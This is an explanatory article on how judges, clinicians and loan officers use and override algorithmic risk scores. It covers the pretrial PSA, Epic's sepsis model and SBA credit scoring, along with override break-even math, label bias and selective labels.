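# Decision support in medicine, criminal justice and lending: how people use algorithmic advice and what goes wrong

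## What is decision support, and when does an override help?

A decision support system is software that gives a person a score, an alert or a recommendation about a case and leaves the decision to that person. Judges see such advice when they decide whether to release someone before trial, doctors and nurses when a patient may be getting worse, and loan officers when a business asks for credit. The software is often simpler than the word "algorithm" suggests. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976 (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*), and many of the tools now in criminal courts just add up points. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on judges and risk scores in *Man and Machine* and found that most of these tools still appear to rest on classical statistics rather than machine learning.

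An override is a final decision that departs from the system's recommendation. A person who never overrides is effectively letting the software decide, and one who overrides mostly when the advice is right makes the decisions less accurate than the software's alone. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares three ways of deciding the same cases: a person without the software (human-alone), the software without a person (AI-alone, even where the "AI" is a list of points), and a person who sees the software's output (human-with-AI).

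### Three cases from data to decision

The bail hearing comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran the randomised trial reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). After an arrest, court staff looked up the person's record and filled in the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. *How the PSA Works*, from APPR, the initiative that supports the tool, lists its nine factors: age, whether the current charge is violent, any pending charge, and six items about past convictions, missed court dates and sentences. Each factor adds points towards one or more of three predictions: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new violent arrest. On APPR's scoring sheet, *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), two or more missed court dates in the past two years add 2 points towards the new-arrest score, as does a past sentence to incarceration.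 The points for a missed court date and a new arrest become scores from 1 to 6, and the points for a new violent arrest become a yes-or-no flag with a threshold of 4.

In Dane County a separate formula turned the scores into advice. It combined them with local considerations and recommended either a signature bond, which is a promise to return with no money down, or cash bail. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence lawyer about the person's job, family and years in the area. Facts like these, which are available to the decision-maker but not to the algorithm, are called private information. By Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, the judge departed from the recommendation in 232 of the 948 cases with a printout, or 24%, and was more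 lenient than the recommendation in 162 of those. In the cases without a printout, the judge's decisions differed from the unseen recommendation 30% of the time, so the advice moved the judge's decisions towards the recommendation, but only slightly.

Hospital clinicians receive some algorithmic advice without asking for it. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, sells a model for detecting it. The second version uses 66 features of the patient's data to produce a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. That is 96 scores per patient per day, any of which could cross the threshold for an alert. Each health system sets its own threshold; Epic suggested 25 for a first evaluation. When the score rises above the threshold,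 an alert prompts a clinician to consider treating for sepsis. The clinician then examines the patient, orders tests or drugs, or dismisses the alert. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a review of such tools, found that the literature is inconsistent about who should receive the alert and what score should trigger escalation.

In the loan example, a bakery wants credit under the 7(a) programme of the US Small Business Administration (SBA), which guarantees part of a private lender's loan. Until the end of February 2026, every application for a 7(a) small loan began with a small-business credit score from the company FICO. Detweiler and Verbeck's *SBA to Sunset FICO SBSS for Small Loans* reports that the minimum score had been 165 since June 2025. A higher score means lower risk, so the threshold caught applicants who scored below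 it. Those above it went on to the lender's own credit analysis.

The agency ended that screen on March 1, 2026, with its notice *Sunset of SBSS Score for 7(a) Small Loans* (2026). *Best Practices* (2026), from the law firm Starfield & Smith, says an earlier version of the new rules let lenders keep using their own scoring models to assess credit history, provided the models did not rely solely on consumer credit scores. The February notice then replaced those rules, as the lenders' association NAGGL explains in *SBA Notice Revising Previously Issued Underwriting Requirements for 7(a) Small Loans*. An SBA official gave lenders the reasoning on a call: "You cannot satisfy repayment ability with a score." Coleman Report's *SBA 7(a) Connect Call Recap* gives the requirement as cash flow of at least 1.10 times debt payments, so a bakery with $100,000 of payments a year would need $110,000. Scores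 keep a larger role elsewhere in lending. McKay writes that a firm may recommend refusing everyone below a cut-off, while employees often make the final decision.

### Prediction, recommendation and default

A score predicts something, and a recommendation adds somebody's choice about what to do with the prediction. Kentucky is a good example of the difference because it introduced scores and recommendations at different times.

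From March 2011, Kentucky scored each defendant from 0 to 24 points. A defendant scored 13, the top of the "moderate" band, if they had another case pending when arrested (7 points), earlier misdemeanour convictions (2), a history of drug or alcohol abuse (2) and no verified local address for the past year (2). If they also lacked a verified means of support, they scored 14, which was "high". Judges saw the band but not the total. In the first months, 90% of cases were rated low or moderate, yet judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of those cases.

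In June 2011 the legislature added a recommendation against money bail for anyone in the low or moderate risk band. Staff calculated the points as before. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared cases on either side of the line between 13 and 14 points, before and after the change, and found that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the line. The raw effect across the low and moderate bands was about 50%, but the same law also required judges to consider the risk band, which some had been ignoring, and Albright reduced the estimate to account for that. The proposed explanation is that judges who follow the legislature's recommendation can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. The results fit that explanation, but the evidence that the recommendation changed judges' decisions is stronger than the evidence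 about why.

In a stronger arrangement, the system's output takes effect unless someone objects. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers could overrule the category. But *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch report from the EU's data protection supervisor, says that they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and that local managers discouraged or even forbade it. It also argues that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automatic, even if a person signs off on the decision.

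The PSA can also work as a mild default. The tool itself makes no recommendation, according to APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*. Instead, each locality writes a grid that assigns a presumed level of supervision to each pair of scores. Judges may depart from the grid, but the guide advises localities to limit the kinds of exception, because too many exceptions could leave the grid with little effect. An override therefore takes more effort and explanation in some places than in others, even when the scores are identical.

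### Counting errors

Suppose a court releases 100 defendants before trial and 30 of them will miss a court date. The base rate, the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, is 30%. (In Dane County, Imai and colleagues recorded base rates of 29.4% for missed court dates, 27.7% for new crimes and 5.7% for violent ones.) A tool flags 40 of the 100, and 20 of those 40 will miss court. The other 20 are false positives, people the tool flagged who will not miss court. The 10 people who will miss court but were not flagged are false negatives. The tool is right about 70 people, but a tool that flags nobody would also be right about 70, so accuracy on its own can be a poor guide.

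Lowering the threshold would catch more of the 30 but also flag more of the other 70. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative rather than empirical, which seems right. Data can show how many extra false positives a lower threshold brings, but deciding how many needless bail orders are worth one kept court date requires a value judgment.

When an outcome is rare, a tool with a low false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alerts. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* evaluates the older first version of Epic's model on 145,885 emergency visits in 2023. Counting sepsis within a six-hour window, the model gave no alert in 95.3% of visits without sepsis, but only 7.6% of its alerts were correct. About 6,600 of the 7,183 alerts were false, because a small error rate among about 140,000 patients without sepsis produces far more alerts than the few thousand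 patients with sepsis do.

Two other measures do not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen case without it. Suppose two defendants who miss court have scores of 5 and 3, and three who appear have scores of 4, 2 and 1. The defendant who misses court has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

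A tool is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match what happens. Of 50 people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 10 should have the outcome. A tool can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, because halving every probability it produces would leave the ranking, and so the AUC, unchanged. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so a score of 25 does not mean a 25% chance of sepsis. A tool that is well calibrated in one place may also be badly calibrated in another. In the places where researchers developed the PSA, a score of 1 went with a success rate of roughly 90%, but APPR warns new users that they can't know their own rate until they have local data.

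### The break-even condition

Take a question with two possible answers and a tool that is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong advice and wrongly overrules a share *w* of the right advice. The tool alone is right in 1 − *e* of cases. With the reviewer, the right decisions are the right advice that the reviewer left alone, (1 − *e*)(1 − *w*), plus the wrong advice that the reviewer fixed, *e·c*. Subtract the tool's own accuracy and what remains is

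**change in accuracy = *e·c* − (1 − *e*)·*w***

Suppose a tool decides 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. A reviewer catches half of its errors and overrules a tenth of its correct advice. That adds 50 correct decisions and loses 90, so the total falls from 900 to 860. Because the tool is right much more often than it is wrong, the reviewer's low rate of mistaken overrides outweighs the higher rate of caught errors. For overrides to improve the total, *c* must exceed *w*(1 − *e*)/*e*, which is 9*w* here. With *w* at a tenth, the reviewer would have to catch more than 90 of the 100 errors.

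| Tool is right in | *c* must exceed | No gain is possible once *w* reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of cases | 2.3 × *w* | 43% |
| 80% | 4 × *w* | 25% |
| 90% | 9 × *w* | 11% |
| 95% | 19 × *w* | 5.3% |
| 99% | 99 × *w* | 1.0% |

As a tool becomes more accurate, it quickly gets harder for a reviewer to improve on it. If the tool is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who wrongly overrides slightly more than one in a hundred of its correct recommendations lowers accuracy, even if they fix all of its errors.

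Put more simply, the condition is that more than half of all overrides must reject wrong advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a closely related condition and applies it to seven clinical datasets, in which clinicians gave their own answer, saw the tool's, and then decided. In one dataset, twelve radiologists read knee scans with a simulated tool that was right 80% of the time. They corrected 203 of its 306 errors (66%) but overruled 249 of its 1,242 right answers (20%). Having overruled that many right answers, they would have had to correct about 81% of the errors to match the tool's accuracy. Their final accuracy was 77%, one percentage point above their unaided accuracy and three points below the tool's.

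The 21 endoscopists who judged video clips of colorectal lesions caught 1,199 of their tool's 2,865 errors (42%), a much smaller share than the radiologists caught. But they overruled only 424 of its 7,715 right answers (5.5%), and the tool was weaker than the radiologists' tool. The endoscopists were 80% accurate with the tool, compared with 77% on their own and 73% for the tool alone. They stood out from the radiologists more for accepting good advice than for spotting bad advice.

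The final decisions beat both the clinicians alone and the tool alone in three of the seven datasets. In the other four, the tool was more accurate than the clinicians, and Campagner and colleagues suspect a "dominance trap", in which a strong tool discourages people from correcting it. They may be right, but part of the pattern can be explained without psychology. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a hospital tool that is right in 90% of cases and doctors who are right in 80%. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree in 260 of 1,000 cases, and the tool is right in 180 of those. Doctors who always insist on their own view lower accuracy to 80%. To improve on the tool, they have to distinguish the 80 disagreements where they are right from the 180 where they are wrong, even though both feel much the same to them.

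People seem to find it hard to tell correct advice from incorrect advice. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), a laboratory study of lie detection, participants who saw predictions from a model with 90% accuracy reached a final accuracy of 76%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) covers ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time, and attributes the disappointing results of AI advice mainly to people's inability to tell when the advice is correct.

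*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube and colleagues, 2026) treats the reviewer's job as signal detection, which means picking out a faint signal from noise. The hit rate is *c* and the false-alarm rate is *w*. A reviewer who merely becomes more suspicious of the tool raises both. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, lowers *c*. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, raises *w*. To raise *c* without raising *w*, the reviewer needs cues that distinguish the tool's errors from its correct advice, and the best source of such cues is private information, which the tool lacks. In an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a formula may predict well who goes to the cinema, but anyone who knows that a person has just broken a leg should overrule its prediction for that person.

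Such knowledge helps less when it repeats what the tool has already used. If a risk score already includes a defendant's long criminal record, a judge who adds severity for that record counts it twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake and concludes that even imperfect decision-makers gain from advice when their information overlaps little with the tool's, but that as the tool improves, it eventually does better alone. This result is theoretical and depends on people continuing to make the mistake.

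How often people override a tool is little guide to whether their overrides help. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a tool that is right two thirds of the time and a person who follows it two thirds of the time. Every decision is right if the person overrides only the tool's errors, but only a third are right if the person overrides only correct advice.

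### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts every error equally. In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose that all 50 errors the reviewer corrected were missed cases of sepsis and all 90 decisions the reviewer spoiled led to needless tests. The reviewer then does more good than harm if one missed case matters more than 1.8 needless tests, and most doctors would agree that it does. If the reviewer instead prevented 50 needless tests and missed 90 cases of sepsis, the harm would be greater than the net loss of 40 correct decisions suggests. Two judges who make the same prediction about a defendant can also reach different decisions because one is more concerned about false negatives.

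People sometimes override a recommendation for reasons other than its prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges passing sentence weigh retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of a new crime, so a judge may agree with the risk score and still reject the recommendation. The two-answer set-up is also a simplification. Bail amounts and treatment doses can take many values, so a person can overrule wrong advice and still choose a wrong answer.

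The formula also requires knowing which advice was right. In August 2018 a judge in Fayette County, Kentucky, set bail of $7,500 for Keith White, who faced drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial, McKay reports. Nobody found out whether he would have come back to court without bail.

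## How good is the advice, and what errors does it carry?

Reviewers can correct only the errors they can notice. Some errors show up in the case itself, as when a defendant turns out to have been in hospital on the day of a missed hearing, but many appear only in the combined outcomes of hundreds or thousands of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the example of Epic's sepsis model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone independent had evaluated it. Doctors and nurses saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how well it worked across a population.

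### Limited accuracy

Studies of criminal risk tools usually report the AUC. *Predictive Validity of Pretrial Risk Assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six pretrial tools and described the results as typically good to excellent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the AUCs ran from 0.64 to 0.73. They also cite a review of sentencing tools that found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people.

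The AUC compares pairs of defendants. A judge has only one, and wants to know how likely that person is to come back.

New Mexico's courts offer a way to translate the figure. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, checked the PSA against 10,872 felony cases from two judicial districts. Its AUC for missed court dates was 0.713, which counts as good by the benchmarks they use. This is how defendants with each score behaved (the last column is calculated from the other two):

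| Score for missing court | Defendants | Appeared | Missed court (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,875 | 90.0% | 290 |
| 2 | 3,069 | 83.2% | 520 |
| 3 | 2,013 | 72.8% | 550 |
| 4 | 1,200 | 63.3% | 440 |
| 5 | 1,004 | 50.0% | 500 |
| 6 | 710 | 48.5% | 370 |

The ranking works, since the appearance rate falls with each step up in score. But a judge who took a 5 or a 6 to mean "will not come back" would be wrong about half of those people. About half of the defendants who missed court had a score of 3 or less, because low scores are much more common.

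People have drawn opposite conclusions from numbers like these. The Pretrial Justice Institute, which used to promote such tools, called for their abolition in 2020 and described their predictions as "very weak guesses about the future". Desmarais, Monahan and Austin (2021), in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, argue that the tools should be compared with an unaided judge who has a few minutes to look through the file. A tool with an AUC of 0.7 can be a weak guide to what one person will do and still predict better than that judge.

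A reviewer has a better chance of correcting this error case by case than any other in this section. About half of defendants who score 6 on the PSA attend every hearing. The PSA uses only nine factors, so a judge who hears why a defendant missed court before may be able to tell which half that person belongs to. But the judge learns very little from what happens afterwards, because one defendant with a 6 attending every hearing doesn't prove the score wrong.

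### The wrong target

A tool can predict its target well and still mislead people if the target is a poor stand-in for what they care about. Developers need a recorded outcome to predict, and the data often don't include the one that matters.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case, a commercial algorithm that a large academic hospital used to find patients for a programme offering extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The algorithm scored patients from the previous year's insurance claims and did not use race. Patients above the 97th percentile were automatic candidates for the programme. For those above the 55th, the software sent their primary care doctor some background and prompted the doctor to consider enrolling them.

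Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. This gap arose because the algorithm predicted the cost of care, which it did about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, the next year's costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. The researchers suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and less trust in doctors. Accurate cost predictions therefore understated how ill Black patients were, and checking the predictions against actual costs would have found little wrong.

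To see how much the target mattered, the researchers trained new models on the same kind of data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Each model predicted the other's outcome reasonably well.

Obermeyer and colleagues also tested whether doctors corrected the algorithm's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the programme had picked patients at random within each band of the algorithm's score, and 26.9% if it had picked those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band. The researchers conclude that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but the gap between 18.3% and 19.2% is so small that it could easily be chance. Although doctors could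 see that a particular patient was ill, they had no way to see that white patients with the same score tended to be healthier.

Researchers call this problem label bias, where the "label" is the outcome a model learns to predict. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) applies a method called AEquity to the choice between costs and chronic conditions as the target. The method aims to show which target would be least biased before anyone builds the full tool. It needed 3% of the available data, which was 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half white. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) uses the same case to study which inputs a tool should have when its target is flawed.

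Criminal risk tools have a similar problem, because they predict rearrest rather than crime. Suppose that 20 out of 100 people with a past arrest reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, and the police arrest half of them in the first and a quarter in the second. The rearrest rates are 10% and 5%. A model trained on those arrests would treat the first group as twice as risky, and new arrest data would appear to confirm this.

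Policing also affects the data that risk tools use. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) describes a hypothetical tool that counts ten risk markers of the kind found in police and court records. Two groups commit violent offences at the same rate, 3%. Among people who will not offend, each marker appears in 15% of records in the lightly policed group and 35% in the heavily policed one. The tool flags 62% of future offenders in both groups, but 64% of the people it flags in the lightly policed group go on to offend, compared with 11% in the heavily policed group. The example assumes that heavier policing adds no markers to the records of future offenders. Relaxing that assumption shrinks the gap from about sixfold to about fivefold.

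It can also be unclear what a score measures. COMPAS is a commercial risk tool that became the centre of a long argument about racial bias. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) finds that its scores identify young defendants (AUC 0.690) almost as well as they identify people who are later rearrested (0.702). The paper treats the result as inconclusive, which is fair because young people are rearrested more often, so a score that predicted rearrest well would also correlate with youth.

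Desmarais, Monahan and Austin accept that official records are biased and recommend also testing tools against other outcomes, such as convictions, filed charges and people's own reports of what they did. They add that a judge without a tool relies on the same records. A judge can ask about the circumstances of an old arrest and give it less weight, but the defendant's file does not show the arrests that other people avoided because fewer police were around.

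### Rare outcomes and "high risk" labels

A flag for a rare outcome is usually wrong, as Epic's sepsis alerts were. How often a flag is right depends on the base rate and on the likelihood ratio, which is the share of true cases that the tool flags divided by the share of other cases that it flags. For a base rate π and a likelihood ratio LR, the odds that a flag is right are

**odds = LR × π / (1 − π)**

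Pollanen calculates the ratio for COMPAS from data on 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. The tool flagged 39.6% of those who were later rearrested for violence and 9.2% of the rest, a ratio of 4.3. The base rate of violent rearrest was 17.3%, under a broad definition and a long follow-up, and 47% of the people flagged were later rearrested for violence.

Violence is much rarer before trial, at less than 1% to 3% of people released, according to Desmarais, Monahan and Austin. If 30 of 1,000 defendants will be rearrested for violence, and the tool separates them from the rest as well as it did in Broward County, it would flag 12 of the 30 and 89 of the other 970. Only 12 of its 101 flags, or 12%, would be right.

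| Base rate | Flags that are right, if LR is 4.3 | LR needed for half to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 17.3% | 47% | 4.8 |
| 5% | 18% | 19 |
| 3% | 12% | 32 |
| 2% | 8% | 49 |
| 1% | 4% | 99 |

The AUC does not show this, because it does not change with the base rate. Pollanen estimates that current tools reach ratios of about 2 to 6. So Desmarais, Monahan and Austin can be right that the tools predict violence much better than chance, and Pollanen can also be right that the tools' flags are usually wrong.

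Recalibrating a tool doesn't make it better at separating higher-risk from lower-risk people, because their ranking stays the same, but it could make the label less misleading. Pollanen proposes printing on the report that a violence flag is right about one time in nine, and that courts would have to detain about nine flagged people to prevent one violent offence. The second figure assumes that detention always prevents the offence.

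In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the gap between label and outcome was even wider. The Appeal's *How a Tool to Help Judges May Be Leading Them Astray* analysed court data on people released between October 2017 and December 2018. Of those with the PSA's violence flag, 99% were not charged with a new violent crime before their case ended. About 1% of flagged people were rearrested for violence, compared with about 0.5% of people without the flag. The flag did point in the right direction, since it went with twice the risk. But "high risk" is a strange name for a 1% chance, and the court was sending nearly everyone it considered high risk to jail, either until they paid bail or with no chance of bail at all. (The figures cover only people who were released, and those who stayed in jail may have been more dangerous.)

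In New Mexico the flag was right more often. Severson and colleagues found a new violent offence in 12.7% of flagged cases and 4.7% of unflagged ones. At those rates, about 620 people in the sample had a new violent offence, and roughly 450 of them had not been flagged.

A Cook County judge who kept a tally might have suspected that the PSA's violence flag overstated the risk. In the data that the PSA's developers used, 7% of people with the highest violence score were rearrested for violence, so a judge who released 100 flagged people would expect seven such rearrests but see about one. Noticing how little the flag added would take far longer, because reliably telling a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk takes about 4,700 released people in each group, by a standard sample-size calculation. Cook County's hearings often lasted less than a minute, although a court spokesperson told The Appeal that judges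 got quarterly reports on new crime among people they had released, with the PSA scores included.

Official guidance can overstate the risk that a flag indicates. Training materials used by Kentucky's court system described flagged people as 17 times more likely to commit violence. A study of more than 160,000 released defendants there had found rates of 3% for flagged people and 1% for defendants overall. When The Appeal asked about the difference, a spokesperson called the training figure a mistake and promised to correct it.

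### Thin credit files

Credit scores draw on more data than criminal risk tools, but the amount varies widely between borrowers. A lender can learn much less from a "thin" file, one with a short history or few accounts, even if the borrower is just as reliable. For example, two borrowers might each miss 5% of their monthly payments in the long run, with each month independent of the last. If the first has a 20-year history, it will nearly always show a missed-payment rate between 2% and 8%. If the second has a one-year history, it has a 54% chance of showing no missed payments and a 12% chance of showing two or more, a rate of at least 17%.

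Blattner and Nelson argued in *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021) that credit scores are noisier for groups that lenders have historically underserved, and that the main cause is limited data rather than badly built models. If so, a better model built from the same data would not help much.

Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, used Experian credit records for a million US households from 2004 to 2015 to compare a widely used score with their own machine learning model, which used only information legally allowed in a credit score. Both were meant to predict whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within two years. The conventional score had an average AUC of about 0.85, and the new model reached 0.91. The conventional score did worse for young, low-income and minority borrowers, and the new model improved on it most for those groups. The data recorded people's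 zip codes but not their race, so the finding about minority borrowers is less direct than the one about age.

Part of the explanation is how the conventional score weights its inputs. Length of credit history accounts for 15% of the variation in the conventional score but only 8% in the new model, and recent applications for credit count for twice as much in the conventional score as in the new model. Young people tend to have short histories and to need new credit, so they lose points for things that predict default rather weakly.

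The comparison is imperfect because nobody outside the scoring companies knows exactly what goes into their models. Still, it suggests that the files already contained information that could have made the scores at least somewhat more accurate. It doesn't show that better modelling could make a one-year history as informative as a 20-year one.

A loan officer can see that a file is thin, which makes this error unusual, but may not know which way to correct the score. Albanesi and Vamossy found that among borrowers with a "subprime" score, the second-lowest category in the study, 22% defaulted at the rate typical of the category above and 15% at the rate typical of the one below. The officer needs other evidence, such as the applicant's cash flow, to tell which group the applicant is in. The paper also cites an official estimate that about 11% of US consumers have no score.

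### Other places and later years

The PSA's developers built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions so that it would work anywhere. Its ranking of defendants seems to hold up across places better than its probabilities do. In New Mexico's First District, 65.0% of defendants appeared in court, compared with 78.9% in the Thirteenth, yet the AUCs for missed court dates were almost identical, at 0.704 and 0.700. Defendants in the First District had somewhat higher scores on average, but that accounts for perhaps a third of the gap in appearance rates. The rest suggests that the same score goes with different risks in the two districts.

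Differences between states can be much larger. In the developers' data, 55% of people with the highest score for new crime were rearrested before their case ended, while in Cook County 24% were charged with a new offence. New Jersey reported that 14% of released people in its highest risk category were rearrested for violence, many times Cook County's rate. A New Jersey court official told The Appeal that release rates might explain some of the difference, since a state that releases nearly everyone also releases riskier people. Release rates can't explain all of it, because Cook County released a larger share of defendants than Kentucky did (84% against 69%) and still saw less violence among people with the violence flag.

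Predictions can also become less accurate when conditions change after a tool is built. Text message reminders can cut missed court dates by as much as a quarter, according to studies cited by The Appeal. If a court starts sending them, a group with a predicted 40% risk of missing court may have an actual risk of 30%, while the tool keeps producing the same scores. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a group that studies technology and civil rights, calls these "zombie predictions". Credit scores had a more severe version of this problem during the housing crisis of 2007 to 2009. Mortgage delinquencies rose markedly among people with high scores, and the AUC of the credit score in Albanesi and Vamossy's study dropped. The AUC of their own model stayed stable, perhaps partly because they retrained it on newer data for each quarter's predictions.

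A judge knows when the court started sending reminders and can guess that the scores are now too high. Working out how much too high requires local outcome data, which few courts seem to have. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that very few validation studies report calibration. Matthew DeMichele, who led the Kentucky study, told The Appeal that many jurisdictions don't collect enough data to evaluate their pretrial programmes, and doubted that many judges know how often defendants in their own court fail to appear.

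Checking the advice can be hard even for a state that wants to do it, such as New Mexico, where 12 of the 13 judicial districts now use the PSA. Severson and colleagues started with 53,268 cases from six of them and had to discard four fifths, largely because the jail records were too poor, with some release logs written by hand.

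## How can anyone tell whether an override was right?

Better records would have kept many of New Mexico's cases from being discarded, but they cannot show every outcome, because the decision under review determines which outcomes can be observed. A detained defendant cannot be rearrested, a rejected applicant cannot default, and an untested patient has no confirmed diagnosis. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels.

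Some overrides are much easier to check than others. If a judge releases someone whom the tool recommended detaining, court records will show what that person did after release, but if the judge detains someone whom the tool recommended releasing, there is no record of what that person would have done. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem as a graduate student consulting for a company that made very small loans. Repayment data showed who was right when loan officers had approved applicants whom the model would have refused. There was no such data when officers had refused applicants whom the model would have approved, because no loan was made. An institution that audits overrides against its own records will therefore find mistakes only in the lenient ones.

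### How missing outcomes mislead

Suppose 100 defendants each have another case pending. The judge releases the 40 whose relatives come to court and promise to bring them back, a fact that no database records. Four of the 40 miss court. If the judge had released the other 60 as well, 30 of them would have missed court. The rate for all 100 would have been 34%, but the data include outcomes only for the 40 who were released, and their rate is 10%. A model trained on these data would underestimate the risk for defendants with a pending case. Testing the model on released defendants would seem to confirm its predictions, because the test data also leave out the defendants who were detained. If the court then relied on the model and released all 100, more than three times as many would miss court as the model predicted.

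An obvious fix is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same recorded characteristics. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a simulation of Virginia's sentencing tool that made this assumption. In the example, we would estimate the 60 detained defendants' risk at 10% when it is really 50%. The fix works only if the judge's decisions did not depend on information missing from the records.

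Lenders have the same problem, and they call their attempts to fill in the missing outcomes "reject inference". A lender might assign each rejected applicant the default rate of approved applicants with similar files, then train a new model on everyone. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) gives an example of how this can go wrong. Staff may reject an applicant who has a good enough credit score because of a County Court Judgment, a British court order to pay a debt. If the data don't record the judgment, the rejected applicants will look like safer people whom the lender approved. A lender can rarely tell how serious the problem is, because that would require the missing information.

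*AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of credit scoring for small businesses in Malaysia, relies on circular reasoning to judge whether loan rejections were right. The researchers built a model from approved applicants and used it to score 264 rejected ones. None scored as low risk, which the researchers took as a sign that the rejections were based on real credit risk and that the model can be extended to new applicants. But none of the 264 got the loan, so there were no repayments to check. The result shows only that the model agreed with the lender, and both could be wrong about the same people.

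In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue that standard corrections for missing outcomes often fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker saw. If every judge detains everyone with a certain kind of record, the data can't show what any of those people would have done if released. Cowgill (2020) reaches a related conclusion about screening job applicants in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*. In Cowgill's model, an algorithm can remove the human biases in its training data only if the past decisions were noisy enough. An employer biased against graduates of a certain college, for instance, can learn how they would perform only if it is inconsistent enough to hire a few of them.

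### Goals that nobody records

An override can also look wrong because the researcher measures the wrong goal, which economists call the omitted payoff problem. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied bail in New York City partly to limit this problem, since state law told judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court. They warn against drawing similar conclusions about sentencing, where judges consider more than risk.

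Even in bail cases, judges may care about more than the law allows. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked whether their algorithm, in reducing missed court dates, increased violent crime or widened racial disparities. In their simulations, it did neither. But researchers can only check goals they have thought of and have data on. If a judge releases a mother so that her children don't go into care, none of these checks would account for that reason.

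### Randomising the advice

One way around selective labels is to randomize whether the judge sees the advice, as the Dane County trial did. The method of Ben-Michael and colleagues then measures how much the advice changes each kind of error, even though nobody knows how many of each there were to begin with.

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases with advice and 1,000 without, either releasing or detaining each defendant. *N* is the unknown number of defendants in each group who would commit no offence if released.

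| | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 700 | 720 | +20 |
| Released and offended (false negatives) | 140 | 137 | −3 |
| Released and did not offend | 560 | 583 | +23 |
| Detained but would not have offended (false positives) | *N* − 560 | *N* − 583 | −23 |

The court can count false negatives directly, and they fall by 3. Although it cannot count false positives, it can work out how much they change. The cases were assigned at random, so *N* should be about the same in both groups. Each of those *N* people is either correctly released or needlessly detained, so if correct releases rise by 23, needless detentions must fall by 23. If *N* is 750, needless detentions fall from 190 to 167, and if *N* is 800, they fall from 240 to 217. Either way, the advice prevents 26 errors in total.

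In practice, *N* will differ between the groups by chance. With 1,000 cases in each, the standard error of the change in false positives is about 22, so a fall of 23 could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a fall that size would take about 7,000 cases per group. The Dane County analysis, which found no significant improvement in the judge's decisions, had fewer than 1,000 per group.

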